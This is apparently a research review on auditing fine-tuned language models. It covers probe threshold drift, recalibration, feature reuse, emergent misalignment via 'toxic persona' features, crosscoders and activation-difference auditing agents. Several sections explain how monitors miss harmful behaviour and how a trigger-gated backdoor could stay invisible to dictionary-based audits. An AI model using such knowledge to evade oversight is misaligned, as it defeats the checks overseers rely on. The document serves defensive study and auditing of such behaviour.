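| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat (Aegis) | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
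| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised to preference training | 2 | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise, in the top row, was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's ratio is 17.4 rather than 15 because it is the average of the ratios from all the reshuffles. The same update caused a probe at a nearby layer to flag 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%.

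In all ten tests where the false-positive rate doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, and a reviewer would at least notice the extra false alarms. On Mistral's next chat release, the probe instead caught fewer harmful prompts, dropping from about three-quarters to about a third, much like the "lowered by 1" row in the example. The AUC fell by only 0.004. This was the only failure of its kind, so it does not show how common such failures are.

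Like the AUC, the similarity between the two models' activations was a poor guide to whether the threshold would still work. The false-positive rate tripled from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, even though their activations scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard similarity index that runs from 0 to 1.

### Why the two phases are hard to compare

The base models had eight failures out of nine and the chat models had three out of nine, but the experiment cannot show that chat models are safer to update, because the phases differed in too many other ways. In Phase 1, every model received raw text and the probe averaged over all tokens. In Phase 2, the chat models received their usual template and the probe averaged over the user's message. Shire and Kim chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule fixed in advance, but no written rule survives for Phase 1.

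The choice of token alone can determine whether a probe's false-positive rate rises or falls when the model is updated. From the chat version of Llama-3-8B to that of Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose to 2.25 times its old value for a probe that averaged over the user's message, but fell to 0.495 times its old value for a probe at the same layer that read only the last token of the template. An auditor therefore can't apply a correction measured with one probe to another probe on the same derivative.

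There is still some reason to think that the step from base model to supervised fine-tuning disrupts the threshold most. On OLMo 2, that step multiplied the rate by 5.9, while the two later steps changed it by about 5% each. The comparison is imperfect because the base model read raw text and the fine-tuned model read text in a template. But Shire and Kim describe similar results from an anonymous concurrent submission, *The base case* (2026). *The base case* moved probes between the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and on to fine-tunes of the final models. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, rankings held but the threshold drifted, though less between post-trained checkpoints than from the base model. According to the paper's subtitle, base-model probes withstand later training best, so an auditor might still prefer one for ranking prompts and expect to reset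 its threshold.

### Adapters trained on safety data

Shire and Kim also trained LoRA adapters on the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model, using either general instructions (Alpaca) or one of two safety datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless). At the worst layer, the Alpaca adapter's false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after 25 training steps and 1.4 times after 100. With PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 21 times the target after 25 steps and 10 times after 100. HH-harmless did similar damage, but its training conversations contained some of the test prompts. The damage was greatest after 25 steps for all three datasets, so a short training run does not guarantee a small change. Each dataset had only one run.

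The difference came from how far the activations moved along the probe's direction. At layer 12, 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF shifted the average harmless activation by about 51 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of a coordinate. The shift was nearly perpendicular to the probe, with a cosine of 0.041, but it was large enough to move the average 2.1 units along the probe (51 × 0.041). The general adapter's shift was 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, or about −0.04 units along the probe. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. If they are right, models fine-tuned to refuse more may set off the most false alarms.

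### Estimating the new rate without labels

Two numbers explain most of the change: the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ on the source model and μ₁ and σ₁ on the derivative. Shire and Kim's two-moment model moves each old score x to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold. In Phase 2 they tested this at up to seven layers per update, 63 cases in all, after recording their predictions. The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90% of them. Many of those rates had hardly moved. Among the 22 that had, the model succeeded in 17, while a version that used only the shift in the mean succeeded in 9.

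The spread matters because the threshold lies far in the tail. In the bell-curve example, increasing the mean by 0.5 raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. Increasing the standard deviation alone to 1.2 raises it to 2.6%, and making both changes raises it to 6.4%.

The model explains a change after the fact, since it needs the new scores of the very prompts whose rate it gives. For a practical check, Shire and Kim take the means and deviations from the stored harmless prompts that set the threshold T, and estimate the rate on other prompts as

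new rate ÷ old rate ≈ [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 2 or more, or of 0.5 or less, triggers a warning. They compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update and layer from Phase 1. One alternative was a rule based on Duan's criteria, which warns when the AUC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

| Check | Share of changed rates it flags | Share of unchanged rates it clears |
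|---|---|---|
| AUC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any difference in the scores' distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

"Changed" here means at least doubled or halved. The 156 combinations come from only nine tests, so the percentages are less certain than they look, but the AUC rule clearly fails. The estimate is hardly better than counting the stored prompts that now reach the threshold, except when prompts are few. With 200 prompts, the estimate ranked the cases better than the count did. Only about two of those prompts lie above a 1% threshold, while the estimate uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200.

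### Repairing the threshold

The simplest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the fine-tuned model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine Phase 1 tests. It also worked when Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, whose original threshold had failed in seven of the nine tests.

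Resetting the threshold can't restore detection that is lost because the derivative's scores separate harmful from harmless prompts less well. On Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset on one collection, and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other. In the remaining tests, detection stayed near its old level or improved. That fits other evidence that post-training seldom makes the classes a probe distinguishes harder to separate. Wu and Wei found that newly fitted probes for truth made fewer errors on OLMo-3's post-trained checkpoints than on its base model. An auditor needs labelled harmful prompts to see a loss of detection. Such prompts also exposed a deliberate change in one of Shire and Kim's experiments.

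Realignment is less reliable for this purpose. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 cases, the 18 tests and nine adapter runs. The false-positive rate ended more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with a regression map, and in 13 with a map limited to a rotation and a shift. Duan's successful repairs don't contradict this, because Duan judged them by AUC. The regression map may miss the target because it shrinks the spread of the scores. In the bell-curve example, a 15% smaller spread would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.3%. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. An auditor who realigns a probe still has to measure the false-positive rate afterwards.

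Another repair is to recompute the means and standard deviations used to standardise the probe's input. This works if the new reference set has the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the probe's training set, which was half and half. When only 1% of the reference prompts were harmful, the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target. In the bell-curve example, the average score of a balanced set is 1.5. Centring on harmless prompts alone moves their average up to where the balanced average was, which raises every score by 1.5 and the false-positive rate to 20%.

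Live traffic is a poor substitute for prompts known to be harmless, because a change in the flag rate could come from a change in the traffic or in the false-positive rate. If 1% of traffic is harmful, an alarm that catches 70% of harmful prompts and has a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.69% of all prompts. A rise to 2.38% could mean that the share of harmful prompts has doubled, or that the false-positive rate has risen to 1.7%.

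### What the reset requires of the stored prompts

The auditor needs the text of the prompts, not just their old scores, because the derivative must be run on them again. The prompts must also come from the same population as those the alarm will monitor. According to Shire and Kim's summary, *The base case* found that matching on traffic from another population left the rate off target. Length alone may matter. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found that ordinary probes that average over tokens missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Shire and Kim truncated every prompt at 512 tokens in Phase 1, so they did not test those thresholds on long prompts.

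The set also has to be free of harmful prompts. Ten high-scoring ones among the 1,000 were enough to push the new threshold so high that it caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The prompts also should not have been in the derivative's training data, which might give them unusual scores. Shire and Kim removed thousands of overlapping examples before training their own adapters, but an auditor who doesn't know what a derivative was trained on can't check for overlap, so prompts the auditor has never published are safer.

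The number of prompts limits how precisely the alarm rate can be estimated. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the rule n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the target rate and r the acceptable relative error, at roughly 95% confidence. Estimating a 1% rate to within half its value takes 1,600 prompts, and estimating it to within a tenth takes 40,000. Across a thousand derivatives, the stricter standard requires 40 million runs, although the prompts are easy to collect.

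Berlin, who works on security detectors at Cisco, resets the whole scoring scale at each release so that 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 a rate of 0.1%. A common scale would let an auditor compare scores between models fine-tuned from the same base. Berlin tested the method on a credit-card fraud detector, not on a language model.

All of this assumes that a prompt that was harmless for the base model is still harmless for the fine-tuned model. That may be false when the label depends on the model's answer, as with a probe that detects lying. Resetting the threshold then requires new labels.

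### When the unit is a whole model

An auditor who has an alarm threshold for single prompts still needs a rule for when to call a whole derivative suspicious. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 harmless prompts through a harmless derivative, with a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. The chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, so an auditor who called a model suspicious after one alarm would call practically every model suspicious.

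*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) analyses the same problem for AI agents, which may trigger an alarm at several points in one task. With a 5% false-positive rate at each of ten independent points, 40% of harmless tasks raise an alarm. If the points are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. In one experiment, Gao ran each task ten times and used a probe to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUC of 0.92 on single runs. At a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 5% of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once, even though the model had not changed between setting the threshold and testing it.

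An auditor could instead count the alarms, but a high count on harmless prompts is more likely to come from a shift in the scores than from a dangerous model. If the alarm rate stayed at 1%, a harmless derivative would usually trigger between 4 and 16 alarms on 1,000 prompts, so 50 would be suspicious. In Shire and Kim's tests, all on ordinary public releases, the rate ranged from about 0.05% to 15%, which would give anything from no alarms to 150. Resetting the threshold removes the shift, but it also fixes the count at about ten for every derivative. Comparing scores within one derivative, for example on a suspect topic and on ordinary prompts, can still be informative, since a uniform shift affects both equally.

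To claim that a rule wrongly condemns at most 5% of harmless derivatives, the auditor has to try it on harmless derivatives. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless units that can certify such a limit,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the permitted false-positive rate and δ the permitted chance that the claim is wrong. With δ = 0.05, a limit of 10% takes 29 derivatives, a limit of 5% takes 59 and a limit of 1% takes 299. Running more prompts through each one does not reduce these numbers. Shire and Kim's 16 updates, several of which share a source model, would be too few even for the 10% limit.

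The derivatives must also be known to be harmless and must resemble the ones under audit. A limit certified on general instruction-tuned adapters may not hold for safety-trained ones, because the two kinds moved the scores on Mistral-7B very differently. Adapters made with the same recipe from the same source model are also not independent of each other.

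## Whether fine-tuning adds features or reuses old ones

If fine-tuning works by changing when existing features fire, an auditor can find the change by comparing those features' activity in the base and fine-tuned models. This comparison misses any new directions that don't match a feature in the base model's dictionary. Experiments have found a good deal of reuse, including in one kind of dangerous behaviour, but most of them searched only among features already in the dictionary.

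### Four kinds of change

For example, a model might have activations with three coordinates and a dictionary with two features, one for insults with direction (1, 0, 0) and one for medicine with direction (0, 1, 0). Fine-tuning could change the activations in four ways.

| Change | Input | Source model | Derivative | Old dictionary's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old feature fires more strongly | An insult | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | Insults 4 |
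| An old feature fires on new inputs | A request for a recipe | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | Insults 3 |
| Old features combine in a new way | A question about a rash | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | Insults 1, medicine 2 |
| A new direction appears | A secret password | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | Nothing |

The categories overlap, since a new combination means that at least one feature fires where it used to be silent, but an auditor has to look for different things in each. An insult feature that fires on recipes is suspicious by itself. In a new combination, each feature may fire at an ordinary strength, and only their appearance together is odd. A dictionary with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion possible pairs, too many to inspect.

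The password does not appear in the feature list, and the whole activation ends up in the reconstruction error. Real dictionaries are less clear-cut because they have many more features than the activation has coordinates, and enough old features can rebuild almost any direction. How new a direction is therefore depends on how many old features it takes to rebuild it and how much of it they fail to capture.

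### Feature drift between base and chat models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly existing features fire. They trained dictionaries on six base models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and applied them to the chat versions at three depths. The dictionaries left 7 to 8 percentage points more variance unexplained on chat text in the chat model than on web text in the base model.

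About 5 of those points came from switching the text to chats, since the base model showed the same loss on chats. Switching to the chat model added only 2 or 3. Much of the loss that such tests seem to attribute to fine-tuning may therefore come from using a dictionary trained on few conversations. The Qwen dictionaries lost little in either step, perhaps because Qwen's base models were pretrained on many conversations.

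To look for drift, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on identical web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of them. On these tokens they compared the dictionary's error with the change that fine-tuning had made:

explained ratio = (average of ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖²) / (average of ‖x_chat − x_base‖²).

The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A value below 1 means the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is, so the old features capture some of the change. But the reconstruction error is still 30% to 70% as large as the change itself, so it could contain a good part of what fine-tuning added.

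The two versions also used different features on the same tokens. The features active in both made up 10% to 50% of those active in either, so if each version had 100 active features, they shared between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as old features taking on new roles. A dictionary that described the chat model's activations badly would give the same result. They rule out that explanation because the dictionary reconstructs the activations well on average, but that average covers all tokens, while the overlap was measured only on the tokens that changed most.

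Their case study of refusal is more direct. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they computed a refusal direction, the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. They ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests, once in the chat model and once in the base model. From each list they took the top 64 directions and fitted a weighted sum of them to the refusal direction. Finally, they removed the fitted direction from the chat model's activations on 100 harmful requests and added it to the activations on 100 harmless ones.

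| | 64 features picked in the chat model | 64 features picked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal (100% before) | about 10% | about 70% |
| Harmless requests refused after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five features were on both lists. Both lists came from the base model's dictionary, so old features are enough to switch off most of the chat model's refusals. These old features are firing on new inputs, since most of the 64 did not stand out on harmful requests in the base model.

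About three-quarters of the refusal direction lies outside the 64 features, since the share that their sum captures is the squared cosine, 0.51² = 0.26. Part of the chat list's advantage may also come simply from its closer fit. Galichin and colleagues also read the two models at different tokens, the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a line break after plain text, so some features may be on only one list because of the template.

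### Persona features in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment, a side effect of narrow fine-tuning, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They looked for its cause with a dictionary of 2.1 million features.

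They had trained the dictionary on GPT-4o's pretrained base model because they hypothesized that the relevant features form during pretraining. They applied it to the finished chat model and to fine-tuned versions of that model, so the dictionary had to still work after both OpenAI's post-training and the later fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues measured each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the features by the increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original chat model with each one, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as the model wrote. Ten features caused the most misalignment without making the model incoherent.

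Feature 10 had the largest effect. In pretraining text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted persona. Wang and colleagues therefore called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the ordinary chat model give malicious responses, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

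The increase in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. The feature was chosen because it rose in models of the same kind, so this was not an independent test. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero, which is a more useful result for auditing. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

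A model can still give harmful answers when its toxic persona feature is not very active. Wang and colleagues found this in some versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written data, which gave both malicious and garbled answers. They regard this as a separate effect, and it nearly vanished when they excluded the less coherent models.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the features without the 44 prompts, using 100 examples from each training set instead. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000. This method requires training data, which an auditor of a public derivative seldom has. Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit in other respects too, because they already knew the behaviour, could produce it readily and had fine-tuned only briefly.

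### The same search on open-weight models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with public dictionaries on four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each model fine-tuned on harmful advice with a twin fine-tuned on sound advice in the same field, so that shifts caused by the field would cancel out. This is a good control, but an auditor would have to train the twin, which again requires knowing what the audited model was fine-tuned on.

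Between 7% and 27% of the features changed at all. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, 7% is about 9,000. Most of the features with the 200 largest rises and 200 largest falls had no obvious connection to alignment, such as those that marked prompt structure or particular tokens. But in every model the rises also included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and the falls included features for refusal and empathy.

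Vetter and colleagues used feature descriptions to choose about 30 features per model, and a fifth of those caused misalignment when steered. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from the fine-tuning itself. Features chosen at random from the same top 200 almost never had such an effect, so the descriptions were useful. But the size of a feature's shift did not correlate with how much misalignment steering produced. An auditor who did not already suspect a villainous persona would have about 400 descriptions to read for each model, and sorting them by shift size would not help find the important ones.

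Ranking features only by increases in activation would also miss those that fine-tuning weakens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features in the GPT-4o dictionary whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. As the title indicates, fine-tuning can do harm by weakening an existing feature.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning does more than amplify a character already present in the base model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compares the answers of models fine-tuned on insecure code with those of base models told to play toxic personas. The fine-tuned models' answers clustered near the top of the rating scale and differed markedly from the role-played ones. Even if a feature from the base model is part of the cause, an auditor may not be able to predict the fine-tuned model's behavior from that feature's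 original description.

### Seven directions from before fine-tuning

An auditor can also track this kind of misalignment without a dictionary. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted seven directions from each of four models before fine-tuning them: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They call the four models base models, but all had already been instruction-tuned.

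For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it, and paired each with 30 questions. The direction d is the difference between the mean activations under the two sets of prompts, scaled to length 1. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed

drift along a trait = (h_now − h_start)·d,

where h is the mean activation over the 115 prompts. This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. For each of the four models, they fitted a random forest (a statistical model that averages many decision trees) to predict from these numbers the percentage of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% raised an alarm.

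On 468 checkpoints from training sets that the forests had not seen, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones (2.0%). It missed 37% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality, and 44% when it used random directions. The source model's alignment-related directions evidently carry information that other directions lack. Monitors based on a dictionary trained for the comparison missed 32% to 42%, but that dictionary was not one of the large public ones.

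The monitor distinguished dangerous fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning, rather than just detecting that the model had changed. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

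The directions carried over more easily than the calibration. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. On a larger Qwen model, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint until Nghiem and colleagues refitted it. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, which matters to an auditor whose only reference point is a model that another developer has already modified. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors.

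These results show that old directions can be enough to detect a change, but they don't show that the model changed only along those directions. If fine-tuning had added a new direction and also lowered harmlessness, the monitor could have detected the change from the drop in harmlessness alone.

### Features that looked new

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models' activations at once, which lets researchers look for features that only one model has. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Each feature has one strength fⱼ for both models, but a separate direction in each:

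x̂_base = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + f_m u_m + b_base

x̂_chat = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m + b_chat

If training shrinks uⱼ to almost nothing while vⱼ stays long, feature j seems to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 apparently chat-only features. Most were artefacts of the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, which is proportional to

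fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖).

The first artefact can make a feature that is weaker in the base model look absent from it. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1, the penalty has weight 1, and the feature contributes a length of 3 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. For the base model, training minimises (0.4 − u)² + u, where u is the length of the base direction. This equals 0.40 at the true length of 0.4 but falls to its minimum of 0.16 at u = 0. For the chat model, the best length is 2.5, so the crosscoder shows the feature only in the chat model.

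The second artefact splits a shared feature in two. One feature with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two separate features that always fire together, one for each model, incur the same total penalty. Training can therefore produce a feature that appears to be chat-only even though the same dictionary contains a matching feature for the base model.

Minder and colleagues checked for both problems by testing whether a rescaled copy of each chat-only direction also helped explain the base model's activations. They then trained a second crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. This version does not push short directions to zero, and it counts a split feature as two toward the limit. Most of its chat-only features showed neither problem in the same test.

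The remaining features are easy to interpret. Some fire when the user states something false or asks the model about its feelings. Several concern refusal but have different triggers. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about a nationality, and another does the reverse. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the chat template's markers, which have no established role in the base model.

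These features also affect what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6%. Over whole answers, however, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

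A genuinely chat-only feature may still not be a new direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat tuning from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Their refusal features are therefore compatible with Galichin and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning reuses old features, which is also based on Gemma 2 2B, but two layers later. Someone could test the two explanations by trying to rebuild each chat-only direction from a few features of the base model's dictionary. The refusal case study is close to such a test, and in it the old features accounted for only about a quarter of the direction.

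### How refusal depends on the training method

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that the features a fine-tuned model uses for refusal depend on the training method, so an auditor may not be able to learn the pattern once and apply it to every derivative. The study trained each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

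In all three models, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Training with reasoning produced the most distinct direction. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the directions from training on example answers and from ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72, so the angle between them grew from 37° to 44°.

The parts of the network responsible for refusal also differed between training methods. Nguyen and colleagues copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to see which components changed the model's tendency to refuse. In Llama trained on example answers, the largest effect came from one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. When reasoning was added to the training, the largest effect came from a late feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. With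 ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks.

This is better evidence that the three directions differ than that they are new. All three could be mixtures of the same old features, and Nguyen and colleagues did not decompose them with the base model's dictionary. The comparison is also confounded because the ORPO models learned from a different set of prompts and the methods produced different amounts of refusal. On one benchmark of harmful requests, Llama gave harmful answers 34% of the time after training on example answers, 7% with reasoning and 1% with ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so it is unclear how much two runs of one method would differ.

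Successive training stages may change the refusal direction less than separate methods applied to the same base model do. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines the checkpoints that OLMo's developer released after each stage. It found no direction that controls refusal in the base model, but found one after supervised fine-tuning, which later stages largely kept. The OLMo probes for whether a prompt is a test showed the same break between the base model and supervised fine-tuning.

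### From most features to the dangerous ones

Even if fine-tuning reuses most features, the dangerous ones may be new. If 99.9% of the features in a 65,536-feature description of a fine-tuned model came from the base model, about 66 would still be new, and one of them could be enough for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

The search method also favours finding reuse. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues ranked the features of an existing dictionary, so they could only find old ones. Steering an ordinary model into misalignment shows that an old direction can produce the behaviour, but a fine-tuned model might produce it in another way. Steering fine-tuned models back towards alignment gives better evidence. In Gemma 2 9B, suppressing one old feature reduced misaligned answers to nearly 1%, whichever of three kinds of harmful advice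 the model had been fine-tuned on. But suppressing the feature that caused the most misalignment in an ordinary Qwen model did not reliably reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned ones.

A plausible reason why emergent misalignment in particular relies on old features is that training can reduce its loss simply by turning up a feature that already exists. Wang and colleagues found that steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made every set of bad advice easier to predict. Pretraining text is full of villains and bad advice, and Vetter and colleagues traced the features that cause misalignment to web pages about domination and villainous characters.

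That reasoning applies to dangerous behaviours that resemble something common in pretraining text. It doesn't imply that the base model has a feature for a password that nobody had written before, or for loyalty to a company that did not exist. Fine-tuning might build these from old features, as could happen with Wu and Che's dessert brand, or it might add a direction that an auditor would have to look for outside the dictionary.

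Even if fine-tuning only reused old features, detection would not be guaranteed. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives malicious answers only after a trigger phrase, and does so by activating the base model's toxic persona feature. The dictionary contains that feature with a correct description, but on prompts without the phrase the feature stays inactive, as it would in a harmless model. Wang and colleagues could detect the persona from a single ordinary prompt because their fine-tuning had made the model broadly misaligned.

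## Finding what the inherited tools leave out

Researchers can use three methods to look for what fine-tuning added that the base model's dictionary misses, and all take less compute than training a new dictionary. The first subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The second trains a small extra dictionary on whatever a shared one fails to reconstruct, and the third uses a language model to describe activations in words. Researchers have found planted behaviours with all three, but mostly in test models that are easier to search than ordinary fine-tuned models.

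### Average differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the same ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each text and each token position they take the two activations at the middle layer and subtract:

δ = h_derivative − h_source.

They then average δ over 10,000 texts at each of the first five positions, which gives five vectors. Differences that depend on a text's subject tend to cancel, so the average keeps what fine-tuning adds regardless of the input. For example, if three texts give differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average is (2, 0).

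This method doesn't use a dictionary, so it can detect a new direction as readily as an old one. A technique named Patchscope translates the vector into words. It gives the fine-tuned model a short prompt that repeats several words after an arrow ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, it replaces the question mark's activation with the average difference, scaled to a suitable length. The model continues the pattern by predicting a token that matches the inserted vector. This is repeated with three sets of words, and only the tokens that rank highly in all three are kept. Another language model picks the scaling that gives the most coherent list.

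For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For one trained on false claims about baking, the top token was "Culinary". At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training subject, depending on the kind of test model.

The same vectors can make the fine-tuned model imitate its fine-tuning data. Minder, Slocum and colleagues steer the model with one vector at a time, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model wrote about high-growth stocks. Steered answers were closer to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers were, according to a model that measures similarity of meaning. An auditor can therefore get a rough sample of fine-tuning data that the derivative's maker never published.

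The method needs 50,000 tokens from each model, a hundredth of the 5 million that Kissane and colleagues used to adjust a dictionary on Mistral. Because the average difference between two models equals the difference between their averages, an auditor can run the source model once, store its five average vectors and reuse them for every model derived from it.

### How much an auditing agent could identify

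Minder, Slocum and colleagues measured how informative the differences are by giving them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5. The agent examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had been trained on harmful advice that also causes emergent misalignment. Another six had been trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

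The agent received the token lists and pairs of steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts, with no hint about the subject. It could then send a few more prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A second language model, which knew the true objective, graded the agent's report from 1 to 5. Black-box agents received only unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts, but some could send more prompts.

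| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had the broad subject right. The differences clearly helped with that, even when the agent sent no prompts. The comparison on details is less precise, because the paper's claim that its agent did over 30 times better rests on a black-box figure of 1%. That is less than one model in 33, so the figure presumably counts individual runs. The black-box agents did well on the secret-word models, which openly reveal that they are playing a game.

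Knowing the subject doesn't tell an auditor whether a derivative is dangerous. For the false-fact models, grades above 2 required specific claims, such as an instruction to bake cakes at 450 degrees. The best agent reached a 4 on fewer than a third of all the test models. A model that gives sound baking advice might produce much the same token list as one that gives false advice. Since all 33 models had a planted objective, the percentages don't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless derivative.

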